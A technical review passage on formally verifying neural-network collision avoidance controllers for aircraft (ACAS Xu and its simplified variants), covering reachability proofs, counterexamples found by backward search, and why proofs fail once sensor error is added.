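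In the later proof, δ is the allowed deviation in the ownship's vertical acceleration. When tau reaches zero, the proved vertical separation is 390 ft for δ = 0, 200 ft for δ = 3 ft/s² and 101 ft for δ = 5 ft/s². The proof fails at 6 ft/s². An NMAC requires a vertical separation of less than 100 ft, so the result for 5 ft/s² leaves almost no margin for motion between the whole-second checks.

These results assume that the pilot responds immediately. To model a delay of up to three seconds, Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot follow any advisory from the previous three seconds and recorded which recent advisories could lead to each cell. NMACs then became reachable, even with δ = 0.

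Julian and Kochenderfer describe how this happens. The ownship is slightly below the intruder, and the network advises a descent. The pilot, still following an older advisory, climbs above the intruder. The network now advises a climb, which is correct for the new position, but the pilot has begun to follow the earlier advice to descend. The ownship drops back towards the intruder's altitude, the network reverses again, and the cycle can continue until an NMAC occurs.

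Julian and Kochenderfer fixed this with an online cost that allows only one reversal per encounter. When the network would reverse a second time, the system repeats its previous advisory instead. With this limit, the reachable set no longer contained an NMAC. (Possible repeated reversals also defeated the HorizontalCAS proof when they added position errors of up to 5%.)

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) also verifies vertical networks, but without stepping through time. It starts from a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. An existing proof shows that an aircraft following this rule stays safe indefinitely. The paper then checks whether the network ever chooses an action that the rule forbids, which turns the closed-loop problem into an open-loop one. The check is exact, so when a network fails it,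 the counterexamples it returns are real.

They applied it to vertical networks with 270 hidden neurons each, larger than Julian and Kochenderfer's. For level intruders, the networks passed when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend" and failed for the other six they checked. In one counterexample, the network advises a climb of at least 1,500 ft/min, then reverses to a descent, which leads to an avoidable NMAC six seconds later.

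This does not contradict the earlier VerticalCAS proof, because the networks and starting states differ. Forward reachability covers only the states the network's advice could lead to, plus those the method adds by over-approximation. Teuber and colleagues check every state from which the rule guarantees safety, which may include states the network would have steered away from earlier.

### Proofs on the prototype networks

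Clavière and colleagues analysed the five of the 45 prototype networks that cover tau = 0, where both aircraft are at the same altitude. The ownship flies at 700 ft/s, the intruder flies straight at 600 ft/s, and each encounter starts when the intruder crosses a circle 8,000 ft from the ownship.

They divided this circle into 629 arcs of 80 ft and the possible headings into 316 small ranges, which gives 198,764 starting boxes. Their method moves only these boxes forward in time, without first covering the whole state space with cells. For each second, it encloses every position the intruder could occupy relative to the ownship during that second, so the proof also covers the time between checks. ReluVal computes the possible advisories. The method merges nearby boxes that share an advisory until at most five remain, which keeps the computation manageable but adds more unreachable states.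 If the proof fails for a starting box, the method splits the box into eight and tries again, up to twice.

After about 12 days, the analysis had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. The figure was around 75% for intruders approaching from the front left or front right, and between 85% and 100% for those from other directions.

The remaining 9.7% doesn't measure how often the networks fail, because an unknown part of it comes from over-approximation and in some of these states no advisory would help. One example is an intruder that starts exactly head-on. The model applies each advisory one second after the measurement, to allow for computing time, so the ownship flies straight for the first second. It can then turn at no more than 3 degrees per second. Even if it turns at that rate as soon as it can, the aircraft are about 485 ft apart at their closest, which counts as a collision in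 this model.

In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues obtained complete proofs for the same five networks, but from much smaller starting regions. Each of their ten closed-loop properties describes an encounter, such as a head-on approach or an intruder closing from the right, and requires the aircraft to stay at least 500 ft apart. Each property fixes both aircraft's starting speeds and headings, but lets the ownship's starting position vary by up to 5,000 ft to either side and 200 ft forwards or backwards.

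They represent the possible states with star sets instead of boxes. A star set consists of all points

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

where c is a centre, the v's are fixed directions, and the α's are numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A box records the range of each variable separately. If the ownship's x and y positions always increase together, the box also contains combinations of a high x and a low y that never occur, whereas a star set can exclude them. Star sets also suit ReLU networks. A layer's weighted sums turn one star set exactly into another, and the two modes of a ReLU split it into two smaller ones.

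The method also records which advisory belongs to which set of positions. In an example with two possible advisories per step, this reduces the number of sets after ten steps from 781,250 to 512.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proved all ten properties with two tools, nnenum and NNV. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per case and NNV took about 39 hours. An earlier conference paper by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, saved time in its NNV runs by skipping ahead to a point at least four seconds before the first turn and adding the position uncertainty there.

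Part of nnenum's speed comes from replacing the nonlinear equations of motion with linear ones derived from simulated trajectories. The strength of its guarantee therefore depends on how closely the linear equations match the nonlinear ones. In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues combined nnenum with Verse, a toolkit that uses simulations to learn how far neighbouring trajectories can spread. The combined method's guarantee is probabilistic, so it is weaker than a proof that covers every case.

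Manzanas Lopez and colleagues contrast their complete proofs with the 75% that Clavière and colleagues achieved for intruders from the side. The comparison favours them because the encounters they chose begin much longer before a collision. If neither aircraft turned, they would collide after 100 seconds in eight of the ten cases and later in the other two, whereas a head-on intruder in the study by Clavière and colleagues arrives in about six seconds. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also let the networks issue an advisory every two seconds instead of every second, so their proofs apply to a slower controller than the networks were designed for.

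They say the ten cases are not meant to cover the whole state space. In all ten, the intruder flies in a straight line at a constant speed and at the same altitude as the ownship. The proofs don't rule out collisions elsewhere in the state space, and searching backwards from collisions is a more direct way to look for them.

The two tools also computed different paths for the ownship. In 1,000 simulations of each case, their ownship positions differed by less than a millionth of a foot in seven cases, but when the intruder approached from directly behind, they differed by 243 ft on average and by as much as 1,100 ft. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues traced the difference to a single step at which the tools produced different advisories, and suggest that small numerical differences in how they compute the motion may be responsible. Both tools still proved the case safe, but the ownship's path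 depended on differences far smaller than any sensor could measure.

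## Are the prototype networks safe even with perfect sensors?

The prototype networks can steer the ownship into an NMAC even when every input is exact. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found such encounters under assumptions that favour the networks. The intruder flies straight at constant speed. The ownship also flies at constant speed and follows each advisory immediately, turning at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Sensor error, a slow pilot or a manoeuvring intruder therefore can't explain these NMACs.

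Bak and Tran had set out to prove that the networks are safe across their full operating range, which covers ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 ft/s, intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 ft/s and all headings. An encounter starts when the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) apart, just outside the distance at which the networks become active. Earlier closed-loop proofs had fixed the speeds or covered only small starting regions. To make the larger problem manageable, Bak and Tran rounded the state before running the network and searched backwards from collisions.

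### Rounding the state

The rounding idea comes from open-loop verification. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, proposed placing a rounding step in front of the network. If f is the network and q the rounding function, the new controller is

f_q(x) = f(q(x))

Because q has finitely many outputs, a verifier can run the network on all of them instead of analysing its neurons. Jia and Rinard trained networks on a HorizontalCAS table that they had extended to several speeds, with 860,672 rounded inputs per network. Running their larger network on all of these inputs took 0.87 seconds, while ReluVal took 171 seconds to check a single property. This method also avoids the rounding-error problem that affects Reluplex, if the verifier runs the same code as the aircraft.

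In a closed loop, the aircraft still move continuously, and the rounding affects only the network's inputs. Bak and Tran round the relative x and y positions, the ownship's heading and the two speeds, and then compute range and bearing from the rounded values. With a 250 ft grid, for example, every intruder between 1,000 and 1,250 ft ahead produces an input of 1,125 ft. Cells in x and y have straight edges, rather than the curved edges of cells in range and bearing, which makes them easy to combine with linear equations of motion.

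### Searching backwards from collisions

The search begins with every possible collision. Only relative positions and headings matter, so Bak and Tran place the intruder at the origin, flying east, and vary the rest. Their first grid had a spacing of 500 ft in position, 100 ft/s in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. Four grid squares cover all ownship positions within 500 ft of the intruder. Combining these with 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 of heading, five final advisories and two vertical cases (level flight, or tau counting down to zero) gives 1,267,200 starting sets.

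For each starting set, the algorithm works back one second at a time:

1. Take the set S and the advisory a that the ownship followed during the last second. Compute P, the set of all states from which a leads into S.
2. Consider each of the five advisories that could have come before a. That earlier advisory and tau determine which of the 45 networks chose a.
3. Find the grid cells that overlap P and run the network on each cell's rounded state. Keep the cells where it outputs a.
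4. If a cell that remains is entirely more than 60,760 ft from the intruder, return "unsafe", because an encounter can start there. Otherwise, go back to step 1 with the parts of P that lie in the remaining cells. Stop when no cells remain.

Suppose a strong left turn would take the ownship from some cell into a collision, but the network advises a weak right turn there. The ownship could not have reached the collision by that left turn, so step 3 discards the cell.

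Step 1 is exact. While the turn rate is constant, the motion follows linear equations with some matrix A, so multiplying by e^(−A) undoes exactly one second of motion. The sets are star sets, which can be multiplied by a matrix without approximation. By contrast, forward reachability on a grid of cells usually adds unreachable states at every step.

Bak and Tran prove that the search is sound, meaning that the rounded system is safe if the search returns "safe" for every starting set. Suppose the rounded system had a path from a valid start to a collision. The final state would lie in one of the starting sets, because they cover all collisions. The state one second earlier would lie in P, and step 3 would keep its cell, because the network outputs the required advisory there. The same argument applies to every earlier second, so the search would follow the path back to its start and report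 it.

### Turning an "unsafe" verdict into a real collision

An "unsafe" verdict by itself applies only to the rounded system. To test whether the original system also fails, Bak and Tran simulate the encounter without rounding, starting from a point in the middle of the unsafe starting region. If the simulation ends in a collision, they have a real counterexample; otherwise, they halve one of the grid spacings and search again.

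Refinement works because rounding matters less as the grid gets finer. Suppose the original system has a small ball of starting states that all lead to the same sequence of advisories and all end in a collision. The motion under a fixed sequence of advisories is linear and reversible, so the ball reaches the collision states as an ellipsoid with nonzero volume. If the grid is fine enough, at least one of the search's starting sets fits inside this ellipsoid, and tracing that set back leads into the original ball.

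The process therefore ends when it finds either a real collision or a grid on which the rounded system is safe. The second outcome doesn't show that the original system is safe, because the process may stop at a coarse grid when a finer one would have exposed a failure.

### What the search found

On the first grid, the search usually found a real collision within a minute. Bak and Tran then tried to prove safety for narrower speed ranges, but some of those attempts also turned up real collisions. They describe four counterexamples in detail, all of which occur in the original system without rounding.

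| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed |
|---|---|---|
| Late turn | 140 ft/s (83 knots) | 1,113 ft/s (660 knots) |
| Tail chase | 114 ft/s (68 knots) | 1,100 ft/s (652 knots) |
| Fast ownship | 964 ft/s (571 knots) | 1,198 ft/s (710 knots) |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s (66 knots) | 390 ft/s (231 knots) |

The tail chase is the most troubling because the networks cause the collision. The intruder approaches from behind and slightly to the left, at the same altitude. With the starting values that Bak and Tran list, the aircraft would pass about 4,250 ft apart if the ownship flew straight. Instead, when the intruder is about 54,500 ft away, the network advises a weak right turn and repeats that advisory for 47 seconds. The turn takes the ownship back into the intruder's path, and the separation falls to 253 ft.

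Simulation studies of collision avoidance usually compare the number of NMACs with and without the system. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

In the late-turn encounter, the network advises a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft still collide. The problem seems to be the choice of turn, since, judging by Bak and Tran's figures, there was probably already enough time to avoid the collision. The ownship starts about 6,500 ft from the intruder's line of flight, and a strong turn in either direction, held from the first advisory, would have kept it circling at least 2,500 ft from that line. Bak and Tran suggest instead that a longer range might fix the problem by allowing an earlier turn.

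The slow-intruder encounter lasts 159 seconds. Late in the encounter, the network switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. At that point the bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

This last case may also be the most relevant to real aircraft. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the ACAS X standards set a maximum ground speed of 600 knots, and the intruders in the other three cases exceed it. Those cases are still failures of the networks, whose operating range includes such speeds, but a system built to the standards would not have to handle them.

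### Where the rounded system is safe

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. They proved the rounded system safe with a grid of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5 degrees. The proof covered 3.7 million starting sets and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

At slightly lower speeds, however, between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the rounded system was safe in level flight but not when tau counted down. Refining the grid led to the fast-ownship counterexample, in which the ownship flies at 964.1 ft/s and tau starts at 75 seconds. When tau reaches zero, the aircraft are 498.5 ft apart, only 1.5 ft inside the NMAC limit.

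The successful proof has little practical value. A speed of 1,000 ft/s is about 592 knots, so almost the whole proved range lies above the standards' maximum. The proof also checks for collisions only at whole seconds. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 ft/s each can cross the 1,000 ft width of the NMAC zone in 0.42 seconds, between two checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the starting sets would extend the method to continuous time, but they didn't do this. This gap doesn't affect the counterexamples, because each one includes a collision at a whole second.

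Bak and Tran also ran their method on the prototype networks in a smaller test at more realistic speeds, with the ownship fixed at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s, as in the HorizontalCAS proof. The method proved all 38,400 starting sets safe in 60.6 seconds, or at most about two processor-hours on their server. The HorizontalCAS proof took 227 CPU-hours for smaller networks, but it covers those networks without rounding.

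### How often random simulation finds the same failures

Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each to find out whether ordinary testing would have revealed the problem. They drew speeds and headings evenly from the whole operating range and kept the other assumptions of the proof.

In level flight, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average. When tau counted down, the average was 0.07, or about seven collisions in 150 million encounters. These collisions are harder to find because the aircraft have to lose vertical separation just as they come close horizontally.

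In the level-flight collisions, the ownship was typically slow and the intruder fast, with average speeds of 133 and 998 ft/s. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two, but the averages are clear.) Random testing missed collisions with faster ownships. In level flight, the fastest ownship in a simulated collision flew at 452 ft/s, while the backward search found a collision with one at 882 ft/s. When tau counted down, the corresponding speeds were 343 and 964 ft/s.

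These rates can't be compared directly with the 1.5 NMACs per 10,000 encounters that Julian and colleagues reported, because their simulations included sensor noise and a statistical model of how aircraft manoeuvre. When an NMAC occurs in such a simulation, it isn't clear whether the noise, the intruder's manoeuvres or the controller caused it. Bak and Tran's results show that the controller alone can cause an NMAC.

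Collisions become much more common when the intruder turns. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, simulated a million level encounters for each of several intruder behaviours, with all speeds, positions and headings drawn at random. The collision rate was about 8 per million when the intruder flew straight, and between 411 and 599 per million when it held a constant turn. (The caption of their table gives the unit as collisions per million, but the column headings say per cent. Only percentages make sense, because a million runs can't produce 0.0008 collisions.)

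### Why tolerance of rounding is not tolerance of noise

The proofs for the rounded system might seem to show that the networks tolerate sensor error. On a 250 ft grid, rounding shifts the intruder's position by up to 125 ft along each axis, yet the system with a fast ownship stays safe at every whole second. However, the shift is a fixed function of the true state s:

error(s) = q(s) − s

The same true state always produces the same error and therefore, for a given previous advisory and tau, the same advisory. Sensor noise can vary even when the true state is the same.

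Suppose an intruder is 10 ft to the right of the ownship's centreline, and the network advises turning away from the intruder. Rounding to the middle of a 250 ft cell always places this intruder 125 ft to the right, so the network always advises a left turn. With a measurement error of up to 125 ft, the reported position could be anywhere from 115 ft to the left to 135 ft to the right. The network might then advise a left turn in one second and a right turn in the next, and the two turns would cancel out. A proof for the rounded system doesn't cover this sequence, because the rounded system never produces it.

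Conversely, a proof that covered every sequence of errors up to the size of the rounding error in each variable would also cover rounding, because rounding produces one such sequence.

Rounding a noisy measurement doesn't remove the noise. An error of 10 ft makes no difference in the middle of a cell, but near an edge it can move the measurement into the next cell, which changes the network's input by 250 ft.

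The backward search could be adapted to include noise. Step 3 would have to keep every state from which the network might output the required advisory for at least one possible measurement. This would leave more states to trace back at every step, so a proof would be harder to obtain. Bak and Tran assumed no noise, although they point out that forward reachability can include it. Sheikhi and Bak list a 100 ft position error among several harder versions of their benchmark but report no results for it.

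### Keeping the table's decisions exactly

Other researchers have addressed the networks' errors by reproducing the table's decisions exactly. One way is to add a Safety Net, a small table that stores the correct advisory for every state where the network's advisory is wrong. The controller checks the Safety Net first and runs the network only if the state isn't there. The controller then gives correct advisories even with a poor network, but a poorer network needs a larger Safety Net.

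*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from August 2026, applies this idea to newly trained networks for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. The horizontal networks give the right advisory at 99.65% of grid points, and the Safety Net corrects the rest, so the combined system matches the table at every grid point. The horizontal networks and their Safety Net together take up 4.76 MiB. Between grid points, the system uses the nearest grid point. An earlier version of the method checked whole regions between grid points, but only for tau = 0 and one pair of speeds.

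The guarantee applies to the simplified tables, which are much smaller than those of the standardised system. HorizontalCAS has 53,792 grid points for each combination of tau and previous advisory. The study estimates that a comparable grid over the standard's full operating range would have about 1.2 billion.

The binary decision diagrams that Boniol and colleagues published in April 2026 go further in this respect, because they reproduce the advisories of the larger ACAS Xu tables. Boniol and colleagues encode each state as a string of bits so that neighbouring grid values differ in only one bit, which tends to create more repeated patterns that can be merged in the diagram. They compared the resulting program with the table at every grid point and found no differences.

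Neither method keeps the costs needed for belief-weighted lookup. The Safety Net study's final networks output only the winning advisory. In the vertical system, networks that learned the scores generally needed a Safety Net at least ten times larger. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the minimum cost would add about 15 bits to their encoding and make the diagrams much larger.

Even if the network matched the table exactly, that wouldn't show that the system avoids collisions, because the table can fail too. Julian and colleagues describe two simulated encounters in which the network avoids an NMAC that occurs with the table. In one, the network alerts seven seconds earlier than the table, and in the other, it turns the opposite way.

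Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, examined a development version of the vertical table for ACAS Xa, which is in the same family as ACAS Xu. For each advisory, they worked out all the intruder positions and speeds for which following it prevents an NMAC. They proved these safe regions correct with a theorem prover, then compared them with the table. In some states, the proof could not show the table's advisory to be safe.

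The comparison by Jeannin and colleagues doesn't establish that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe, although Teuber and colleagues describe this line of work as having shown that. The comparison rejects an advisory unless it would be safe to follow indefinitely, even if ACAS X would strengthen or reverse it in time. It also leaves out the online costs. A mismatch therefore identifies a state that needs further investigation, but doesn't always lead to an NMAC.

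Backward search could test a table more directly. It only needs to run the controller on a finite list of states, and a table that uses the nearest grid point already rounds its inputs, so a proof would apply to the controller itself, not a rounded substitute. The main difficulty is that the tables use range and bearing, which gives their cells curved edges. Boniol and colleagues use their diagrams to check open-loop properties of the tables, but neither they nor the Safety Net study follows the advisories through a whole encounter.

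## What happened when position errors were added to the proof?

When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the intruder's measured position to be wrong by up to 5% of its range, they could no longer prove that HorizontalCAS avoids NMACs. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports both this result and the successful proof for perfect sensors. The failed proof doesn't establish that such errors cause collisions, but it does show that the errors can make the networks switch between strong left and strong right turns.

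### How measurement error enters the proof

With perfect sensors, the network receives the true state x. With measurement error, it receives an estimate

x̂ = x + e

where e is the error. No proof can cover errors of unlimited size, so e has to lie in some bounded set E. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) uses the same model, with a separate bound on each component of the error. The bound can depend on the state and on time, so the model can represent an error that grows with range.

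Let c ⊕ E be the enlarged cell, which contains every point x + e with x in cell c and e in E. The rule for computing the reachable cells then becomes

R(t + 1) = all cells that overlap F(c, a) for some c in R(t) and some a in A(c ⊕ E)

The only change from the perfect-sensor proof is that A(c ⊕ E), the set of all advisories the network gives anywhere in the enlarged cell, replaces A(c). F(c, a), the region the aircraft can reach in the next second, still starts from the original cell, because a wrong measurement changes the advisory but not the aircraft's current position. If the algorithm also enlarged the cell when computing F, a 500 ft error would extend the reachable region by another 500 ft every second.

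Suppose a cell contains intruders about 10,000 ft ahead and 20 to 120 ft to the right of the ownship's centreline, and the network always advises a strong turn away from the intruder. With perfect sensors, it can only advise strong left. If the sideways error can be up to 500 ft, the enlarged cell extends from 480 ft left of the centreline to 620 ft right of it. The network advises strong right for intruders left of the centreline, so the proof has to cover both turns.

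The rule doesn't restrict how the error in one second relates to the error in the next. A successful proof would therefore cover a constant offset, random noise and even errors that an opponent chose to cause a collision. But it also has to cover sequences of errors that a real sensor would almost never produce.

### Assumptions that resemble measurement error

Several closed-loop studies cover a range of positions but assume no measurement error. A proof that includes measurement error has to hold for a different set of cases. Let π be the controller, x₀ the starting state and X₀ the set of possible starting states.

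- Initial-state uncertainty: the aircraft stay apart for every x₀ in X₀, when the controller issues π(x_t) at each time t.
- Measurement error: the aircraft stay apart for every x₀ in X₀ and every sequence of errors e₀, e₁, e₂, … in E, when the controller issues π(x_t + e_t).

Clavière and colleagues make the first assumption and note that each starting state leads to exactly one trajectory. With measurement error, one starting state can lead to many trajectories. If two advisories are possible every second, there are over a million possible sequences of advisories after 20 seconds.

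The terminology can hide this difference. Sheikhi and Bak describe an earlier closed-loop study by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues as covering "a few hundred feet of position uncertainty", but the phrase refers to the starting positions in the encounter, not to the networks' inputs. Sheikhi and Bak's eight benchmark tests also vary the starting positions, along with speeds and headings, and none includes sensor noise.

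A proof can also allow for inexact turns while still assuming that the controller receives exact positions. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020) studied networks for ACAS sXu, a variant of ACAS Xu for small unmanned aircraft. They trained 50 networks on an early prototype of the system's horizontal table and tested them in two ways.

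The first test was for local robustness, an open-loop property. A network is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same advisory for every input within a distance δ of x. Irfan and colleagues grouped neighbouring table entries with the same advisory into boxes and used the verification tool Marabou to check whether the network gave that advisory throughout each box. If it didn't, they split the box to estimate how much of its volume was robust. They checked about 1% of the boxes for 45 of the networks. The median network was robust in 99.66% of the tested volume, and the worst in 67.03%.

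These percentages don't measure tolerance of sensor error at the boundaries between advisories, because the boxes leave those boundaries out. Irfan and colleagues had a good reason to exclude them, since even a perfect controller has to change its advisory somewhere. But the boundaries matter most for a closed-loop proof, because a small error there can change the advisory.

The second test was a closed-loop proof using the same method as the HorizontalCAS proof. The ownship flies at 186 ft/s and the intruder at 142 ft/s, and the networks receive the true state. With exact turn rates, the proved separation is 1,000 ft when the aircraft reach the same altitude. It falls to 819 ft when turn rates can deviate by up to 0.1 degrees per second (δ = 0.1). When δ is 0.2, it falls to 475 ft, which is too small to rule out an NMAC.

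The closed-loop proof assumes that the networks receive exact inputs, so it does not show that they tolerate sensor error. A reader could miss this because the paper uses δ for both the input distance and the turn rate, and because the abstract states that the networks' closed-loop behaviour prevents a collision even though they are not always locally robust.

### The 5% experiment

To add position errors to the networks' inputs, Julian and Kochenderfer moved the x and y bounds of each cell outwards by 5% of the distance from the ownship to the cell's centre, then recomputed the possible advisories. They kept the relative heading, both speeds and tau exact.

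The allowed error along each axis is 5% of the range, which is 50 ft at 1,000 ft and 2,500 ft at 50,000 ft, the maximum range of HorizontalCAS. For an intruder directly ahead, a sideways error of 5% changes the bearing by about 3 degrees. An error of 2,500 ft along the line between the aircraft equals the distance they can close in about 6.5 seconds at the speeds in the proof.

Sheikhi and Bak suggest a noisy version of their benchmark with an error of 100 ft in each aircraft's position. Together, these errors can change the relative position by up to 200 ft, which is 5% of the range at 4,000 ft. Their version is therefore much less demanding than Julian and Kochenderfer's at long range, but more demanding close to the ownship.

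With position errors, ReluVal took about 100 times as long to find the possible advisories as it had with perfect sensors, because it has to split larger regions more often before it gets an answer. The calculation took 227 CPU-hours with perfect sensors, so a hundredfold increase would amount to about two and a half years on one processor.

The extra computation did not produce a proof. In many cells, both strong left and strong right were possible, whatever the previous advisory had been. Sheikhi and Bak note that selecting the network by the previous advisory normally helps prevent rapid switching near the boundary between two advisories. The 5% error was too large for this to work in many cells.

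The effect on the ownship's path can be large. At 200 ft/s, a strong left turn of 3.5 degrees per second moves the ownship about 2,150 ft sideways in 20 seconds. If the advisory alternates between strong left and strong right every second, the ownship moves only about 120 ft, so in a head-on encounter it would fly almost straight at the intruder.

The paper's summaries give a more favourable impression than the experiment does. The abstract states that the method "can incorporate uncertainties such as pilot delay and sensor error", which is true, since enlarging the cells incorporates sensor error. The introduction describes both uncertainties as "proven safe". That is correct for pilot delay after a change to the vertical system, but the experiment contradicts it for sensor error. The conclusion mentions the pilot-delay result and omits sensor error.

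Julian and Kochenderfer tested several values of δ for turn rates and vertical accelerations, but they report results for only one size of position error. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how large an error the proof could tolerate. The proof might succeed at 4% or fail at 0.1%. They also don't say whether they used the original networks or the ones they had retrained to alert earlier.

### Why the failed proof doesn't show a collision

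Forward reachability can fail because the cells are too large. Irfan and colleagues' closed-loop proof was inconclusive with 6.86 million cells but succeeded when they divided the same state space into 34.6 million. The networks and the aircraft had not changed, so over-approximation must have caused the first failure.

Over-approximation may also have contributed to the failure at 5%, because the algorithm keeps one list of advisories per cell. In the earlier example, the intruder's true position is 20 to 120 ft right of the centreline, and its measured position can be up to 480 ft left. Suppose the network advises strong right only when the measured position is at least 450 ft left. An intruder 50 ft or less to the right could produce such a measurement, but one 100 ft to the right could not. The algorithm would still allow strong right for every intruder in the cell.

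Smaller cells would reduce this effect, but they can't remove the measurement error. With an error of up to 500 ft either way, a cell 100 ft wide becomes 1,100 ft wide. Halving the cell reduces the enlarged width only to 1,050 ft, and further splitting can't take it below 1,000 ft. An intruder near the centreline could therefore still lead to either turn advisory, however fine the grid. With perfect sensors, by contrast, splitting a cell often leaves pieces that each have only one possible advisory.

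Even if both turns are possible in a cell, an NMAC requires a sequence of turns. The reachable set contains such sequences, but some may depend on positions added by rounding to whole cells. To show that the system is unsafe, someone would have to find a starting state and a list of errors, each within the 5% limit, and confirm by simulation that they end in an NMAC. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* contains no such example. *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* sets out to find concrete failures of this kind.

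### Would fewer reversals fix the problem?

Julian and Kochenderfer write that the problem "can be fixed" by penalising reversals more heavily or by adding an online cost that prevents repeated reversals. They do not report testing either remedy with sensor error. The evidence for the online cost comes from VerticalCAS with a delayed pilot response, where limiting the system to one reversal removed the reachable NMACs.

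That evidence doesn't apply directly to sensor error, because the VerticalCAS controller always received the true state and only the pilot's response was late. Sensor error can make the advisory itself wrong. Suppose the network correctly advises a right turn, and a bad measurement then causes a reversal to the left. With a limit of one reversal, the system would have to keep turning left even after the measurements improved.

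A limit would therefore prevent alternating turns but could commit the ownship to the wrong turn. This may matter little if the intruder is distant and almost head-on, because a sustained turn in either direction could create enough separation. It is more serious if the intruder is crossing, because one direction can take the ownship behind the intruder and the other into its path. A proof could succeed only if both directions were safe wherever an error could determine which one the system keeps.

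The limit would also have to count indirect reversals. If it counted only direct changes from left to right, the system could turn left, issue clear of conflict for a second and then turn right without using up its reversal. The proof would have to include the last turn direction and whether the system had already reversed, which would increase the number of cases.

A heavier penalty on reversals changes the table and therefore the networks. To see how large a change they might need, suppose a simplified rule in which an ownship turning left reverses only when the measured intruder is more than h feet left of the centreline, and one turning right reverses only when the intruder is more than h feet to the right. If the sideways error can be as large as ε feet, h must be at least ε to prevent measurement error alone from causing repeated reversals when the intruder is on the centreline. With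 an error of 5% of the range, h must be at least 500 ft at a range of 10,000 ft and 2,500 ft at 50,000 ft.

A wider gap makes the system slower to correct a wrong first turn. At 10,000 ft, an ownship that had turned towards an intruder 400 ft off the centreline would keep turning towards it until the measured offset exceeded 500 ft. The actual networks also use heading, tau and range, so the gap they need could be smaller or larger. Retraining them with a heavier penalty and repeating the reachability analysis would test this directly. Both remedies seem plausible, but the paper doesn't show that the problem can be fixed.

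### Errors in speed and heading

An error in an intruder's estimated speed or heading can shift its projected position. Suppose an intruder flies at 600 ft/s and the tracker overestimates its speed by 5%, or 30 ft/s. A projection 40 seconds ahead would place the intruder 1,200 ft too far along its path. A heading error of 3 degrees would instead place it about 1,260 ft to one side. Both distances are more than twice the 500 ft NMAC limit.

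The HorizontalCAS networks have no speed inputs and their table covers only one pair of speeds, so they can't adjust if the intruder flies at 200 ft/s instead of the assumed 185 ft/s. That would be an error in the proof's assumption about the aircraft, not a measurement error, which is a difference between the true speed and the network's input. The method could cover heading error, since relative heading is an input, but the 5% experiment enlarged the cells only in x and y.

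The prototype networks receive both speeds, so a proof could include speed error by enlarging the cells in those two dimensions, though the number of cells is the main obstacle. The ACAS sXu networks that Irfan and colleagues trained also have speed inputs, but their closed-loop proof fixes both speeds and leaves variable speeds to future work. Clavière and colleagues also fix both speeds. Sheikhi and Bak suggest a harder benchmark in which each aircraft can speed up or slow down by 5 ft/s every second, but this changes the true speed and doesn't add error to the measured speed.

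The closest result comes from Bak and Tran, who round the speeds the network receives as well as the positions. This introduces a limited speed error, but as with position, the same true speed always produces the same error. A tracker could overestimate an intruder's speed in one encounter and underestimate the same speed in another, and the proof covers only one of these cases.

No known closed-loop proof bounds speed error for HorizontalCAS or the prototype networks. Such a proof would be most useful if it treated position and velocity errors together, because the tracker may infer speed and heading from successive positions, which would relate their errors. A set E that allowed every combination of position and velocity error would be safe to use, but it would include combinations the tracker can't produce, which would make a proof harder to obtain.

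### Hamilton-Jacobi verification with state uncertainty

A newer method might reduce the over-approximation that makes the failed HorizontalCAS proof hard to interpret. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) work backwards from unsafe states, as Bak and Tran do. They compute a value V(x, t) for every state x on a grid and every time t, rather than tracing back separate sets. V(x, t) is the smallest safety margin the system will have from time t until the end of the period under the worst possible errors. For collision avoidance, the margin could be the distance between the aircraft minus 500 ft. A state is safe for the whole period if its V is positive at the start.

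Hamilton-Jacobi analysis usually assumes that the controller knows the true state. Lin and colleagues replace the unknown measurement process with x + e, where e has a known bound, and treat the existing controller as part of the system's motion. If f gives the rate at which the state changes, the central calculation is

H = min over e in E of ∇V(x, t) · f(x, π(x + e))

The gradient ∇V points towards safer states, so the product measures how quickly the system is moving towards safety. The minimum corresponds to the error that moves the system towards danger fastest. The full version also includes disturbances such as wind, which affect the motion directly. As in the cell-based proof, the error appears only in the controller's input, and the motion starts from the true state x.

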